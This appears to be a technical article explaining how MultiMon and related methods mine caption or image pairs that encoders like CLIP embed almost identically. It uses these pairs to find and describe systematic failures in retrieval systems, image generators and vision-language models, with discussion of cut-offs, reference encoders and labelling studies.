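# Finding a model's systematic failures by searching for inputs its encoder conflates

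## What it means for an encoder to conflate two inputs

An encoder is the part of an AI model that turns an input, such as a sentence, photograph or sound clip, into a vector or set of vectors called an embedding. The rest of the system works from this embedding. Image generators, chatbots that accept pictures and search engines all contain encoders, often the same few, because developers reuse encoders that others have trained. An encoder conflates two inputs when it gives them nearly the same embedding although they mean different things. A system that uses the encoder may then treat the two inputs alike, so a user who asks for a shelf with a few books may get one with many.

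Conflated pairs are easy to search for. A program can embed a large collection of captions or images, pick out the pairs whose embeddings almost coincide, and discard those that mean the same thing. The remaining pairs show distinctions that the encoder loses, including some that no tester had thought to check. Deciding whether a pair amounts to a failure of the larger system requires a further argument, whose premises often hold only approximately.

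### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Take a toy encoder that turns each caption into two numbers. It maps "a shelf with a few books" to (3, 4), "a shelf with many books" to (4, 3) and "a dog on a beach" to (4, −3). The usual way to compare two embeddings $a$ and $b$ is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

All three vectors have length 5. The two shelf captions score (3×4 + 4×3)/25 = 0.96, while "a few books" and the dog score (3×4 − 4×3)/25 = 0. A score of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Changing a vector's length, such as by doubling it, doesn't affect the score. Real embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same.

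An encoder conflates two inputs when it places them close together despite a difference that matters. Encoders are mostly meant to place different inputs close together when the difference doesn't matter. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz et al., 2020) gives the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* whose answer is in a passage that uses the word "villain". A keyword search would struggle to connect the question and the passage, but a good encoder places them near each other.

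### How CLIP learns to match images with captions

Much of the work on conflation concerns CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a pair of encoders from OpenAI, one for images and one for text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images with their accompanying texts from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ = 32,768 such pairs. Both encoders project their outputs into a common space and scale them to length 1, so that the dot product of two embeddings equals their cosine similarity. If $u_i$ is the embedding of image $i$ and $v_j$ that of caption $j$, training minimises

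$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\alpha\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{\alpha\,u_i\cdot v_j}}+\log\frac{e^{\alpha\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{\alpha\,u_j\cdot v_i}}\right]$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct caption for image $i$, out of all the captions in the batch. The right-hand fraction is the same for the correct image, given caption $i$. Training raises the similarity of each real pair, through the numerators, and lowers the similarity of the $N^2-N$ wrong pairings, just over a billion per batch, through the denominators. The scale $\alpha$ sets how strongly the probabilities favor the most similar pairing. Training adjusts it, starting from about 14, with a cap of 100. At the cap, a lead of only 0.01 in cosine similarity multiplies the odds of a match by about 2.7.

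This objective does not require the embedding to record everything in a caption. "A shelf with a few books" only has to match its image better than the other captions in the batch do. A random batch will seldom contain the same sentence with "many" in place of "few", so recording "shelf" and "books" is usually enough. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) had already made the general point about image classifiers that cross-entropy, the type of loss CLIP also uses, gives a network no incentive to account for every feature relevant to the right answer.

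CLIP's text encoder computes a vector at every position in the caption, but the training objective uses only the vector at the end-of-text marker.

### Where the encoder sits in a larger system

A downstream system is any system that takes its input from the encoder. In the search system of Karpukhin and colleagues, one encoder turns 21 million Wikipedia passages into vectors of 768 numbers ahead of time. A second encoder turns the user's question into a vector, and the system returns the passages, typically 20 to 100, whose vectors have the largest dot product with the question's vector. A separate model then reads those passages to find the answer. The system could compare questions with passages in more expressive ways, but then it could not compute the passage vectors in advance.

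A text-to-image generator first runs the prompt through an encoder. In Stable Diffusion v1-1, according to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, this is CLIP's text encoder, whose weights stay fixed, and its output goes to the network that gradually turns noise into a picture. Vision-language models instead take images as input and answer questions about them in text. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) describes the common open-source design, in which a CLIP image encoder processes the picture, a small adapter translates the encoder's output for a language model, and the language model writes the reply.

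### The argument from erroneous agreement

Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, introduced the term erroneous agreement for inputs that produce the same output but should not. They built MultiMon, a program that mines such pairs from collections of captions, on the observation that at least one of the two outputs must be wrong. Spelled out for an encoder, the argument runs:

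1. The system's output depends on the input only through the embedding.
2. The two inputs have the same embedding.
3. No single output is correct for both inputs.
4. Therefore the system gives at least one of them a wrong output.

This argument is useful because it doesn't require knowing the correct output for either input, but it doesn't establish which of the two the model gets wrong.

Image generators start from random noise, so one embedding can yield many pictures, but two captions with exactly the same embedding still share the same distribution over pictures. Let $p$ be the chance that a picture from this distribution fits one caption and $q$ the chance that it fits the other. No picture fits both, so $p+q\le 1$. If the system draws one picture independently for each caption, both are right with probability $pq$, which is at most 1/4, so at least one picture is wrong with probability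 at least 3/4.

Two different texts can have nearly equal embeddings, but exact ties may hardly ever occur. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in decoder-only language models, the kind behind most chatbots, two different prompts almost surely never produce the same internal state at the last word. They also compared the states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no collision in any model they tried. Their theorem does not cover CLIP, but CLIP's text encoder also prevents each position from drawing on later ones and takes its embedding from the end of the text, so an exact tie between two captions would be surprising.

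Images are different because their pixels can be adjusted almost continuously. Jacobsen and colleagues trained a classifier that they could run backwards. Its final vector has one part that determines the class and another that has no effect on it. They combined the class-determining part from one image with the other part from a second image, then ran the network backwards. The resulting pictures looked like the second image but gave exactly the same probabilities over 1,000 classes as the first.

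Pairs mined from existing collections have embeddings that are close but not identical, and the similarity cut-offs in use are looser than they seem. The distance between two vectors of length 1 is $\sqrt{2-2\cos}$. *Eyes Wide Shut?* uses a cut-off of 0.95 cosine similarity for image pairs, at which the embeddings are 0.32 apart. Tong and colleagues count a caption pair as a success above 0.88, at which the embeddings are 0.49 apart, about half the length of either vector. A downstream system could in principle learn to respond to a gap of that size. High similarity therefore makes a wrong output more likely but doesn't guarantee it, so someone still has to run the system to check.

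**The system may use more than the compared vector.** The ranking step in the search system above meets the first premise exactly, since the question affects the ranking only through its one vector. Stable Diffusion does not, because it uses the text encoder's vectors at all positions, while the similarity score compares a single vector derived from the end of the text. To test which positions matter, *Magnet* (2024) swapped the vectors at some of them for versions computed without the prompt's colour words. It reports that the end marker and the padding after it significantly affect the attributes in the picture, and cites earlier work showing that the individual words do too. The later generator SDXL (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) combines position-by-position outputs from two text encoders and adds a single summary vector from one of them.

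Vision-language models also depart from the premise. Li, Koh and Du (2024) point out in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP with the Same Vision Encoder* that LLaVA-1.5 reads 576 vectors, one for each image patch, while CLIP's own score uses one vector for the whole image.

An extra route does not always help, though. In *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022) built a generator that produces images from a CLIP image embedding and also receives the caption by a second route. They hoped the caption would supply what CLIP misses, such as which attribute belongs to which object, but it helped little. So a conflated pair is strong evidence about a search engine but weaker evidence about a generator, for which it only suggests that the other vectors may be similar too.

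**The two inputs must not share a correct output.** "A man" and "a man in a hat" mean different things, but a picture of a man in a hat satisfies both, so a generator that draws it for both has made no mistake. Tong and colleagues allowed for this in their manual check of pictures by having annotators also mark pairs such as "a nice house" and "a lovely house", which describe the same set of images. Whether two inputs share a correct output depends on the task as much as on the pair. A wind turbine at rest and one in motion can look identical in a photograph but not in a video. Two photographs of a dog, one facing left and one facing right, call for the same answer if the question is which animal they show, but opposite answers if the question is which way it faces. *Eyes Wide Shut?* concludes only that one of two conflated images is "likely encoded ambiguously", which is more cautious than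 the conclusion of the caption work. That caution seems right, since only an output for a particular task can be correct or incorrect, not an embedding on its own.

### Why the search needs a reference encoder

A collection of 100,000 captions contains about five billion pairs, too many for people to read, and the pairs with the highest similarity will include many duplicates and paraphrases. The usual remedy is a reference encoder, a second encoder used to check whether two inputs really differ. The search keeps a pair only if the encoder under test places the two inputs close together and the reference encoder places them far apart.

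To compare captions, Tong and colleagues used DistilRoBERTa, a text-only model. To compare images, *Eyes Wide Shut?* uses DINOv2, which was trained on images without any language and which earlier evidence suggests captures more visual detail than CLIP. The cut-offs are a matter of choice. *Eyes Wide Shut?* requires a CLIP similarity above 0.95 and a DINOv2 similarity below 0.6, whereas *Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024) sets the limits at 0.9 and 0.55, then keeps the 200 pairs with the highest CLIP similarity.

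The search misses a pair when the reference encoder loses the same distinction as the tested encoder, because the pair then looks like a paraphrase and is filtered out. This is a risk for text, since earlier work cited by Tong and colleagues shows that BERT, the model from which DistilRoBERTa descends, struggles to encode negation. MultiMon still found negation failures in CLIP, so the two encoders' weaknesses overlapped only partly there. A strict cut-off loses more pairs. Tong and colleagues required a DistilRoBERTa similarity below 0.7 to exclude duplicates, and acknowledge that many pairs with different meanings score higher. The reference encoder can also separate inputs whose difference is irrelevant to the task. A person can remove those pairs afterwards, but never sees the pairs that the filter removed. Finding no failures in a category is therefore weak evidence that the tested encoder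 handles it well.

### How conflation differs from an ordinary adversarial example

The best-known way to make a neural network fail is to change an input slightly, so that a person would still give it the same label but the network gives a different one. Jacobsen and colleagues compare this failure with its opposite, using an oracle $o$, which is a human judge or the true answer. For a classifier $D$, the familiar adversarial example $x^*$ of an input $x$ satisfies $o(x^*)=o(x)$ but $D(x^*)\ne D(x)$, because the network is too sensitive to an irrelevant change. An invariance-based adversarial example has $o(x^*)\ne o(x)$, but the network's output, or its activations at some layer, stay the same because the network is too insensitive to a relevant change. Conflation is the approximate form of this second error, measured at the encoder's output, with the reference encoder as a more practical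 substitute for the oracle. *Adversarial Semantic Collisions* (Song, Rush and Shmatikov, 2020) constructs unrelated texts that language models treat as equivalent, and likewise calls such collisions the "inverse" of adversarial examples.

Defending against one error can worsen the other. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) found that classifiers trained to ignore small perturbations were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended ones. Some changes within the range that training covers alter the true label, and a network that has learned to ignore everything in that range will ignore those changes too.

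## MultiMon: mining caption pairs that CLIP encodes alike

MultiMon, built by Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, first searches a large collection of sentences for pairs that CLIP's text encoder conflates. A language model then reads some of these pairs and describes the kinds of difference that the encoder seems to lose. Finally, a language model writes new pairs from each description, and CLIP scores them to test whether the description predicts further conflations. Each conflated pair is an individual failure, and a systematic failure is a category of such pairs described clearly enough that someone could produce new examples. A developer can write tests or collect training data for a category such as "ignores quantifiers", but can do little with one odd pair.

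### From a pile of captions to "ignores quantifiers"

Tong and colleagues mined two public collections. MS-COCO contains photographs of everyday scenes with human-written captions, and SNLI contains sentences for training models to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. MultiMon checks every pair of sentences, using DistilRoBERTa as the reference encoder, and ranks the passing pairs by CLIP similarity. It doesn't generate pictures or videos at this stage, which saves a lot of time because some of the generators needed over a minute per output.

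A collection of $n$ sentences contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. SNLI's 157,351 sentences make about 12.4 billion pairs, of which MultiMon kept 33,922, or one in 365,000. COCO's 616,767 captions make about 190 billion pairs, of which it kept 2,131,440, or one in 89,000. The number of pairs grows with the square of the collection's size, so even at these low rates, a random sample of about 5,000 COCO captions or 10,000 SNLI sentences would yield 150 pairs, as many as the next step uses.

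Tong and colleagues give "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups" as an example of a mined pair. They put the 150 pairs with the highest CLIP similarity into a prompt for a language model, choosing that number to fit the model's context window. In their released code, a person pastes the pairs in by hand. They describe the pairs in the prompt as sentences that an embedding model encodes very similarly although they convey different concepts. They then ask for as many general types of failure as possible, specific enough to produce new examples from, with a focus on differences that matter visually. They ran the prompt three times per language model and combined the lists. GPT-4's lists included the failure that embedding models may not distinguish quantifiers such as "few", "some" and "many", so pictures could show the wrong number of objects.

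In the last step, GPT-4 used this description to write 82 new caption pairs in two batches of 41, the most it would produce in one reply. For example, it paired "A bowl with many apples" with "A bowl with few apples", and "A street with numerous cars" with "A street with a handful of cars". The new quantifier pairs had an average CLIP similarity of 0.950. The category's success rate, the share of new pairs that exceeded the 0.88 cut-off, was 98.7%.

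### The fourteen categories

The table gives the success rate for each category that each language model named. GPT-4 wrote all the new pairs, so the columns differ only in which model wrote the description. A dash means the model did not name the category.

| Category | What differs between the two captions | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | whether something is the case or not | 100% | 95.1% | 89.0% |
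| Quantifiers | "few", "some", "many" | 98.7% | 43.9% | – |
| Temporal differences | past, present or future | 96.2% | 98.7% | – |
| Semantic roles (bag of words) | who does what to whom | 91.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Absence vs presence | whether an object is there | 91.5% | 96.1% | – |
| Spatial relations | where things are | 89.6% | 81.4% | 87.8% |
| Subtle differences | small shifts of meaning or mood | 86.6% | 93.9% | 79.5% |
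| Numerical differences | how many people or objects | 72.0% | – | 68.5% |
| Near synonyms | words with similar meanings | 65.9% | – | 56.1% |
| Granularity | how intense an action is | 62.5% | 64.6% | 42.3% |
| Subject identity | gender, age or species | 62.2% | 81.7% | 48.8% |
| Action and state | what the subject is doing | 41.5% | 59.8% | – |
| Attribute differences | colour, size and similar properties | 35.3% | – | 18.4% |
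| Homonyms | words with several meanings | 1.2% | 47.9% | – |

Seven of GPT-4's categories exceed 75% and eleven exceed 50%, although the paper's text gives the second count as twelve. The 1.2% for homonyms is one pair out of 82.

Most of the categories at the top depend on small words such as "not", "few" and "without", or on word order, while several at the bottom change the words for things, properties or actions. CLIP's training would lead one to expect roughly this pattern. But the pairs also differ in lexical overlap, measured here by the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both texts. The two apple captions share four of six distinct words (0.67). "A dog barking at the mailman" and "A dog sleeping on the porch", GPT-4's example of a difference in action, share three of nine (0.33). Part of the gap between 98.7% for quantifiers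 and 41.5% for actions may therefore come from how much GPT-4 rewrote each caption.

The fourteen categories also overlap. A sky "without clouds" could illustrate either negation or absence, and some quantifiers are hard to separate from numbers. A language model that grouped the same pairs more coarsely would report fewer failures of the same encoder. When Tong and colleagues reran MultiMon on T5, a text encoder that some other image generators use, it found eight categories with an average success rate of 77.3%. They describe the failure on temporal differences as unique to T5, although CLIP's list has a category of the same name. T5's category concerns the time of day, such as sunrise and midnight, while CLIP's concerns past, present and future.

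### How much depends on the language model

GPT-4 named 14 categories, Claude 11 and GPT-3.5 8. On the five that all three named, their average success rates were 80.2%, 83.3% and 69.5% respectively. Tong and colleagues attribute the differences to the quality of the descriptions, and the results for the quantifier category support this. GPT-4's description focuses on words like "few" and "many". Claude's also covers singular and plural nouns, and the pairs that GPT-4 wrote from it succeeded only 43.9% of the time.

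Some rows compare descriptions that have little in common. Claude's entry under homonyms is about metaphorical and abstract language, so its 47.9% doesn't show that Claude described homonyms better than GPT-4 did. Claude's entry under absence and presence is about missing detail, as when only one of two captions mentions an audience, so a picture with an audience could suit both.

The choice of model for writing the new pairs matters even more. Tong and colleagues had each language model write pairs from the same seven GPT-4 descriptions. For quantifiers, 98.7% of GPT-4's pairs succeeded, compared with 65.8% of Claude's and none of GPT-3.5's. For temporal differences, only 4.2% of GPT-3.5's pairs succeeded, while both other models exceeded 96%. Since the encoder and the descriptions stayed the same, a low success rate is poor evidence that the encoder handles a category well. Someone who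 used only GPT-3.5 might have concluded that CLIP reliably distinguishes "few" from "many". Homonyms may be a similar case, since 51.1% of Claude's pairs succeeded with the same description from which GPT-4 wrote only one successful pair.

A language model might also repeat failures it had read about in training instead of learning from the mined pairs. Tong and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4 the same prompt without the pairs. It named only two of the fourteen categories, homonyms and subtle differences, with success rates of 4.9% and 53.7% (29.3% on average). With the pairs, the rates for these categories were 1.2% and 86.6%, so mining improved the description of subtle differences but not that of homonyms. The larger benefit was the other twelve categories, which GPT-4 named only when given the pairs. This is fair evidence that the mined pairs contributed most of the list, though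 a prompt designed to draw on the research literature would probably have led GPT-4 to name negation and word order as well, since earlier studies of text encoders had already covered them.

### What a success rate leaves open

MultiMon uses CLIP similarity both to find the original pairs and to score the new ones. A high success rate therefore shows that new pairs written from a description also have similar embeddings, but not that the two captions in each pair describe different pictures. The DistilRoBERTa filter applies only to the mined pairs. Tong and colleagues considered a similar filter for the new pairs but left it out because most of them described different pictures regardless of their DistilRoBERTa similarity. Without that filter, if the language model wrote the same sentence twice, the pair would count as a success.

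This seems to affect a minority of pairs. When two authors inspected pictures generated from MultiMon's captions, they marked about 9% of the prompts as visually identical and found at least one wrong picture for 80% of the pairs. But the problem is likely to be concentrated in certain categories, most clearly near synonyms, because an encoder should give similar embeddings to words with similar meanings. GPT-4 even attributed the failures in this category to the model's "inability to recognize semantic similarity", although it had been shown sentences that CLIP rated as highly similar. The category's 65.9% success rate could just as well count correct behaviour.

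Even among quantifiers, some pairs are doubtful. A table with four books on it satisfies both "A table with several books" and "A table with a few books", so the argument from erroneous agreement does not apply to that pair, though it does apply to the bowls with many and few apples.

A similarity of 0.88 is also not very unusual between captions. Deka, Sethi and Ali (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Vision-Language Grounding*, compared six short prompts for a human subject, using one of CLIP's smaller versions. The lowest similarity among the 15 pairs was 0.78, and five pairs scored clearly above 0.88. One of those five was "a person" and "a woman", at 0.90, and both would fit a picture of a woman. Tong and colleagues note that the right cut-off depends on the model, so these numbers don't transfer exactly to the model they used. Still, short captions on the same subject seem to have high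 similarity even when the encoder hasn't failed.

In the system that Deka and colleagues tested, captions with similar embeddings could still produce different outputs. A detector finds the people in a photograph, and CLIP selects the one whose embedding is most similar to the prompt's. The prompt affects the choice only through its embedding. With the prompts "a person" and "a human", which had a similarity of 0.94, CLIP selected different regions in 17% of 263 photographs. Across all 15 pairs of prompts, caption similarity accounted for only 34% of the variation in how often the two prompts led to different choices ($r=-0.58$). When two candidates are nearly tied, a small change in similarity can change which one CLIP selects. The 34% is a rough figure, because this was a small study of a single system and the 15 pairs reuse the same six prompts.

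There is a further doubt about comparing captions with each other at all, because CLIP's training only ever compares captions with images. Researchers have had a related dispute about images. Some hold that training leaves the similarity between two images unconstrained, while Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, argue that the similarities between images and captions already determine it. Their algebra carries over to captions. Let the rows of a matrix $U$ be $d$ linearly independent image embeddings, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. The similarities of a caption embedding $v$ to these images are then

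$$s=Uv,\qquad\text{so}\qquad v=U^{-1}s.$$

Two captions that match all of these images equally well must therefore have the same embedding, so caption similarity is not an arbitrary measure. We can conclude much less from nearly equal embeddings, because two captions' scores for the same image can differ by as much as the distance between their embeddings, which is 0.49 at the cut-off. A much smaller difference can decide a match in CLIP, so CLIP might still match both captions to the right images even when MultiMon counts the pair as a success. Checking this requires a test with images.

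### What the collection lets through and leaves out

DistilRoBERTa reads only text, but the mined pairs are meant to differ in what they depict. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg et al., 2026) shows that text similarity and image similarity can differ widely. In one COCO example, a vision encoder gives two city photographs a similarity of 0.96, but a text encoder gives their captions only 0.44, because one set describes red double-decker buses and the other an old building with a spire at night. The image and caption similarities differ by more than 0.4, in either direction, for about 2% of COCO pairs. The paper uses different encoders from MultiMon's, so this is not an error rate for MultiMon's filter. But 2% is nearly 1,800 times the share of COCO pairs that MultiMon keeps, so even rare mistakes by a text-only filter could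 make up a noticeable part of what MultiMon mines.

Another problem, specific to COCO, is that it has about five captions per photograph, so roughly 1.2 million of its possible pairs describe the same photograph. Two people may mention different things in the same scene, and DistilRoBERTa may then rate their captions as different. But it would be correct for CLIP to encode them similarly, since one picture fits both. Anyone rerunning the search on COCO could easily improve it by excluding these pairs.

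The search also cannot find a distinction that is missing from the captions it mines. Only COCO led to the category of temporal differences, and only SNLI led to numerical differences. The language model receives only the top 150 pairs, about one in 14,000 of those mined from COCO, so the fourteen categories describe the most extreme conflations and may leave out common ones whose encodings are slightly less similar. Tong and colleagues recommend using varied collections or combining several. They add that companies hosting image generators could mine their users' requests, which would bring the search closer to the failures people encounter.

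### Compared with tests that people design

Researchers had found some of these failures earlier by designing tests for them. Winoground, Thrush and colleagues' 2022 benchmark, checks whether a model can match two images with two captions that use the same words in a different order. In 2023, Yuksekgonul and colleagues used benchmarks to show that CLIP treats a caption much like an unordered collection of words. MultiMon found the same weakness without a test designed for it. GPT-4 wrote pairs such as "A man teaching a woman" and "A woman teaching a man" from MultiMon's description of the weakness, and 91.5% of the pairs in this category succeeded.

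In a test like Winoground, each caption has its own image, so a wrong match is an error regardless of how similar the captions' embeddings are. Researchers can also use such a test to compare many models on the same items. Unlike MultiMon, though, it requires its builders to suspect the weakness first. It works well to use mining to suggest a category, then measure the weakness with a fixed set of captioned images.

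*NaturalBench* (2024) partly combines them. It mines pairs of captioned photographs that CLIP-like models match wrongly, such as pairs from one collection, Flickr30K, that both OpenCLIP and BLIP-2 got wrong. For its matching test, it removed pairs in which one caption could describe both images. The original captions therefore show which matches are correct, and the method avoids both the 0.88 cut-off and the problem of shared correct outputs. However, it requires images, whereas MultiMon can use any collection of sentences.

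People can also learn about failures from users. *FineGRAIN* (2025) analyses complaints to identify 27 categories of failure in image generators, with 25 to 30 handwritten prompts for each. Annotators then label whether each generated picture shows the failure. These labels are much better evidence of a faulty picture than a similarity score is. But complaints only arrive once people are using a system, whereas MultiMon can run as soon as the encoder exists. Complaints also only mention errors that users notice.

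### Compared with slice discovery

A separate line of work looks for groups of inputs on which an image classifier or object detector does badly. Slice discovery algorithms take a trained model and a set of labelled images, and return subsets, or slices, that have a high error rate and ideally something in common. A person then tries to describe each slice, for example as "stop signs in snow". Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, count such a description as correct if the model's accuracy on the group $\Phi$ falls far enough below its accuracy on the whole class $D$:

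$$\mathrm{Gap}(f,\Phi)=\mathrm{accuracy}(f,D)-\mathrm{accuracy}(f,\Phi)>\tau$$

Both accuracies require correct labels. MultiMon doesn't need them, so it can be used for image generation, where a prompt has many acceptable outputs. However, Johnson and colleagues' definition compares each group with a baseline, while MultiMon's success rate is an absolute figure. Its closest equivalent to a baseline is the 29.3% from the test without mined pairs.

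Johnson and colleagues showed 40 slices to 15 people and checked their descriptions on new images. Participants did better with slices from two leading algorithms than with a random sample of the model's errors. But the number of images in a slice that fitted a person's description did not predict whether the description was correct, and different people often described the same slice differently. Language models reading MultiMon's pairs have a similar task, and their lists differed too. A description that fits all 150 mined pairs could still be wrong about the encoder, which is why MultiMon needs its third step, generating new pairs. This also takes less work than the check by Johnson and colleagues, who had to search for matching images and label up to 40 of them by hand for each description.

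### Later work

Like MultiMon, several recent systems aim to find describable failures automatically, but they use a model's answers instead of its embeddings. *ProbeLLM* (2026) collects a language model's errors after a checking step, embeds each question together with information about the error, and groups similar cases. A language model then describes each group. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) trains a model to ask questions that a vision-language model gets wrong, with another vision-language model as the judge. It found 126 failures, compared with 109 for the best alternative. Both approaches give more direct evidence of failure than similar embeddings do, but they require running the full model and judging its answers, which mining avoids.

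*Learning to Group and Order* (2026) uses the same kind of pair for training. It pairs images that are close under CLIP but not under DINO, a vision-only encoder, and trains a vision-language model on tasks that require comparing them. This improved overall performance more than pairing each image with its nearest neighbours in CLIP did. The paper attributes the gain to the images having similar general content but different local details, which the model has to learn to distinguish.

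The most direct successor is TED (thesaurus error detector), by two of MultiMon's authors and a colleague. Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025), in *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, look for instructions that a language model treats alike although people expect them to have different effects. They name MultiMon as the closest earlier work. An ordinary embedding of the word "enthusiastic" would capture its meaning, but TED needs a vector for its effect on the model's writing. It takes a plain prompt $x$, such as a request for an article about cats, and the output $o_w$ that the model produces when the prompt also contains the phrase $w$. The vector for the phrase is the gradient

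$$e(w)=\nabla_{e(x)}\log p(o_w\mid x),$$

averaged over 100 prompts. It gives the direction in which the embedding of the plain prompt would have to move to make the "enthusiastic" output more likely. If two phrases have nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98 for the model Llama 3 8B, TED predicts that requesting one will also produce the other.

Jones and colleagues used human annotators instead of a reference encoder. Three annotators judged each candidate pair, and a pair counted as unexpected only if all three agreed. This removes the risk that a second encoder shares the first one's weakness, but the cost of annotation limited them to 1,260 of 27,084 possible pairs. To measure success, they ran the model on 100 prompts per pair and had GPT-4 judge whether the predicted side effect appeared, rather than checking similarity again. When Llama 3 wrote articles,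 letters and similar texts, the side effects that TED predicted appeared 79.7% of the time on average. For pairs chosen only because people expected no such effect, the figure was 48.1%, about what choosing at random between two texts would give.

According to GPT-4's judgments, asking Llama 3 to be "enthusiastic" made its writing more dishonest 97% of the time. One enthusiastic article about the James Webb Space Telescope said the telescope had found water vapour in the atmosphere of Mars. GPT-4 is an imperfect judge, but in a sample of 200 comparisons, annotators were unanimous on three-quarters, and GPT-4 agreed with them on 97% of those. TED still searches for unexpected similarity, and it tests the resulting predictions against what the model writes.

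## From caption encoder to image, video and 3D generators

Similar embeddings matter to a user only if they lead to a wrong picture. Tong and colleagues measured how often this happens by generating pictures from MultiMon's captions and labelling them by hand.

### The labelling study

Tong and colleagues compared 100 caption pairs from MultiMon with 100 from a baseline that skipped the search for conflated captions. The baseline gave the language model random pairs of COCO captions, then had it name categories and write new pairs as in MultiMon. One baseline pair was "A woman painting a beautiful landscape" and "A beautiful landscape painting on a wall". If image generators failed only because a language model wrote the captions, both sets would produce failures about equally often.

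Each pair went to a generator chosen at random from Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL and Midjourney 5.1. Two authors, who didn't know which set a pair came from, saw each picture next to both captions and decided whether it matched the first, the second or neither. A pair counted as failed if at least one of its two pictures got the wrong caption or "neither". By this measure, 80.0% of MultiMon's pairs failed, against 20.5% of the baseline pairs. The baseline figure probably includes a half point because the study pooled the two annotators' labels, which would make it 41 of 200 judgements.

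A pair counts as a failure if even one of its pictures is wrong, so between 40% and 80% of the pictures from MultiMon's pairs were wrong. A generator that received the same embedding for both captions would fail on at least 75% of pairs, provided no picture fits both. The real generators therefore did roughly as badly as if they had received identical embeddings, although some of their pictures matched neither caption, and those errors may have nothing to do with conflation.

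Two features of the design probably widen the gap between the sets. The captions in a MultiMon pair often differ by only a word or two, while the baseline captions can describe quite different scenes. If a picture is missing a detail, an annotator can still match it to the right baseline caption, but often not to the right MultiMon caption. A stricter baseline would pair captions that are as similar in wording as MultiMon's but that CLIP separates well. The annotators also marked about 9% of MultiMon's prompts as visually identical. If they had to guess on these, two independent guesses would produce a failure three times out of four, which could explain about 7 of the 80 percentage points. Neither problem comes close to explaining a gap of 60 points.

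### Where the 0.88 cut-off comes from

Tong and colleagues used the same labels to set how similar two embeddings must be for a pair to count as a success. The share of failed pairs rose fairly steadily with CLIP similarity and jumped at 0.88, where about 65% of pairs failed, so they chose 0.88 as the cut-off. Both pictures were correct for about a third of pairs near the cut-off, so a category with a success rate of 100%, such as negation, can still produce correct pictures.

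The cut-off is based on only 200 pairs and four generators. If most of the low-similarity pairs came from the baseline, part of the rise may reflect other differences between the two sets.

For video and 3D, the paper gives only examples selected from the incorrect outputs. VideoFusion, a text-to-video model, generated a spinning turbine for the prompt "a wind turbine at rest". Shap-E, which generates 3D objects, put eight chairs instead of four around a dining table. These examples show that the failures also occur in video and 3D, but not how often.

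### Generators with other encoders

CLIP alone does not seem to cause these failures, because Tong and colleagues also found them in DeepFloyd, whose T5 text encoder was trained on text without images, and in DALL-E 3, whose encoder is proprietary. They took 27 prompts from the figures in the first version of their paper and judged the generated images by hand. They report that 70.8% of the inputs failed on DeepFloyd and 69.3% on DALL-E 3.

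Neither figure is possible with 27 prompts and one verdict each, since 19 failures would be 70.4% and 18 would be 66.7%. The first figure fits 17 out of 24. The second fits no total up to 27, though 18 out of 26 comes close at 69.2%. The appendix lists 27 prompts and doesn't explain the mismatch, so the safest reading of both results is "about 70% of roughly two dozen prompts".

The prompts came from figures that showed failures of CLIP-based generators, and there was no baseline set, so the 70% isn't comparable with the 80% and 20% above. Some prompts, such as "a birthday cake with 7 candles", have a clear right answer, but it is hard to say what a correct picture of "a plane flying below the sky" would look like.

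The eight categories that MultiMon found for T5 itself are:

- time of day, such as sunrise and midnight
- negation and antonyms, such as liking and not liking cats
- homonyms, such as "orange" the colour and the fruit
- comparatives and superlatives
- real and hypothetical situations, such as "I have a horse" and "If I had a horse"
- implicit and explicit context, such as a sky with no bird and a sky full of birds
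- pronouns, such as "he" and "they"
- semantic roles, such as whether the knight or the dragon is attacking

The paper's description for comparatives is about cars following trucks and is identical to a description of spatial relations elsewhere in the paper, so it's unclear what the comparatives category tested. Tong and colleagues consider failures involving time of day and pronouns to be unique to T5. They show prompts of these kinds that fail on the T5-based DeepFloyd but work on Stable Diffusion XL, which uses CLIP, so some failures depend on the encoder. But negation, homonyms and semantic roles are on the lists for both encoders, although the two learned from different data in different ways.

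### Negation, counting and spatial relations in current generators

The best scores for image generators on GenEval, a benchmark of short prompts about objects, colours, counts and positions, rose from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90, according to *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026). The benchmark is now nearly saturated, and some of the remaining errors come from its automatic checker. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 pictures that the checker had rejected and judged 83.7% of them correct.

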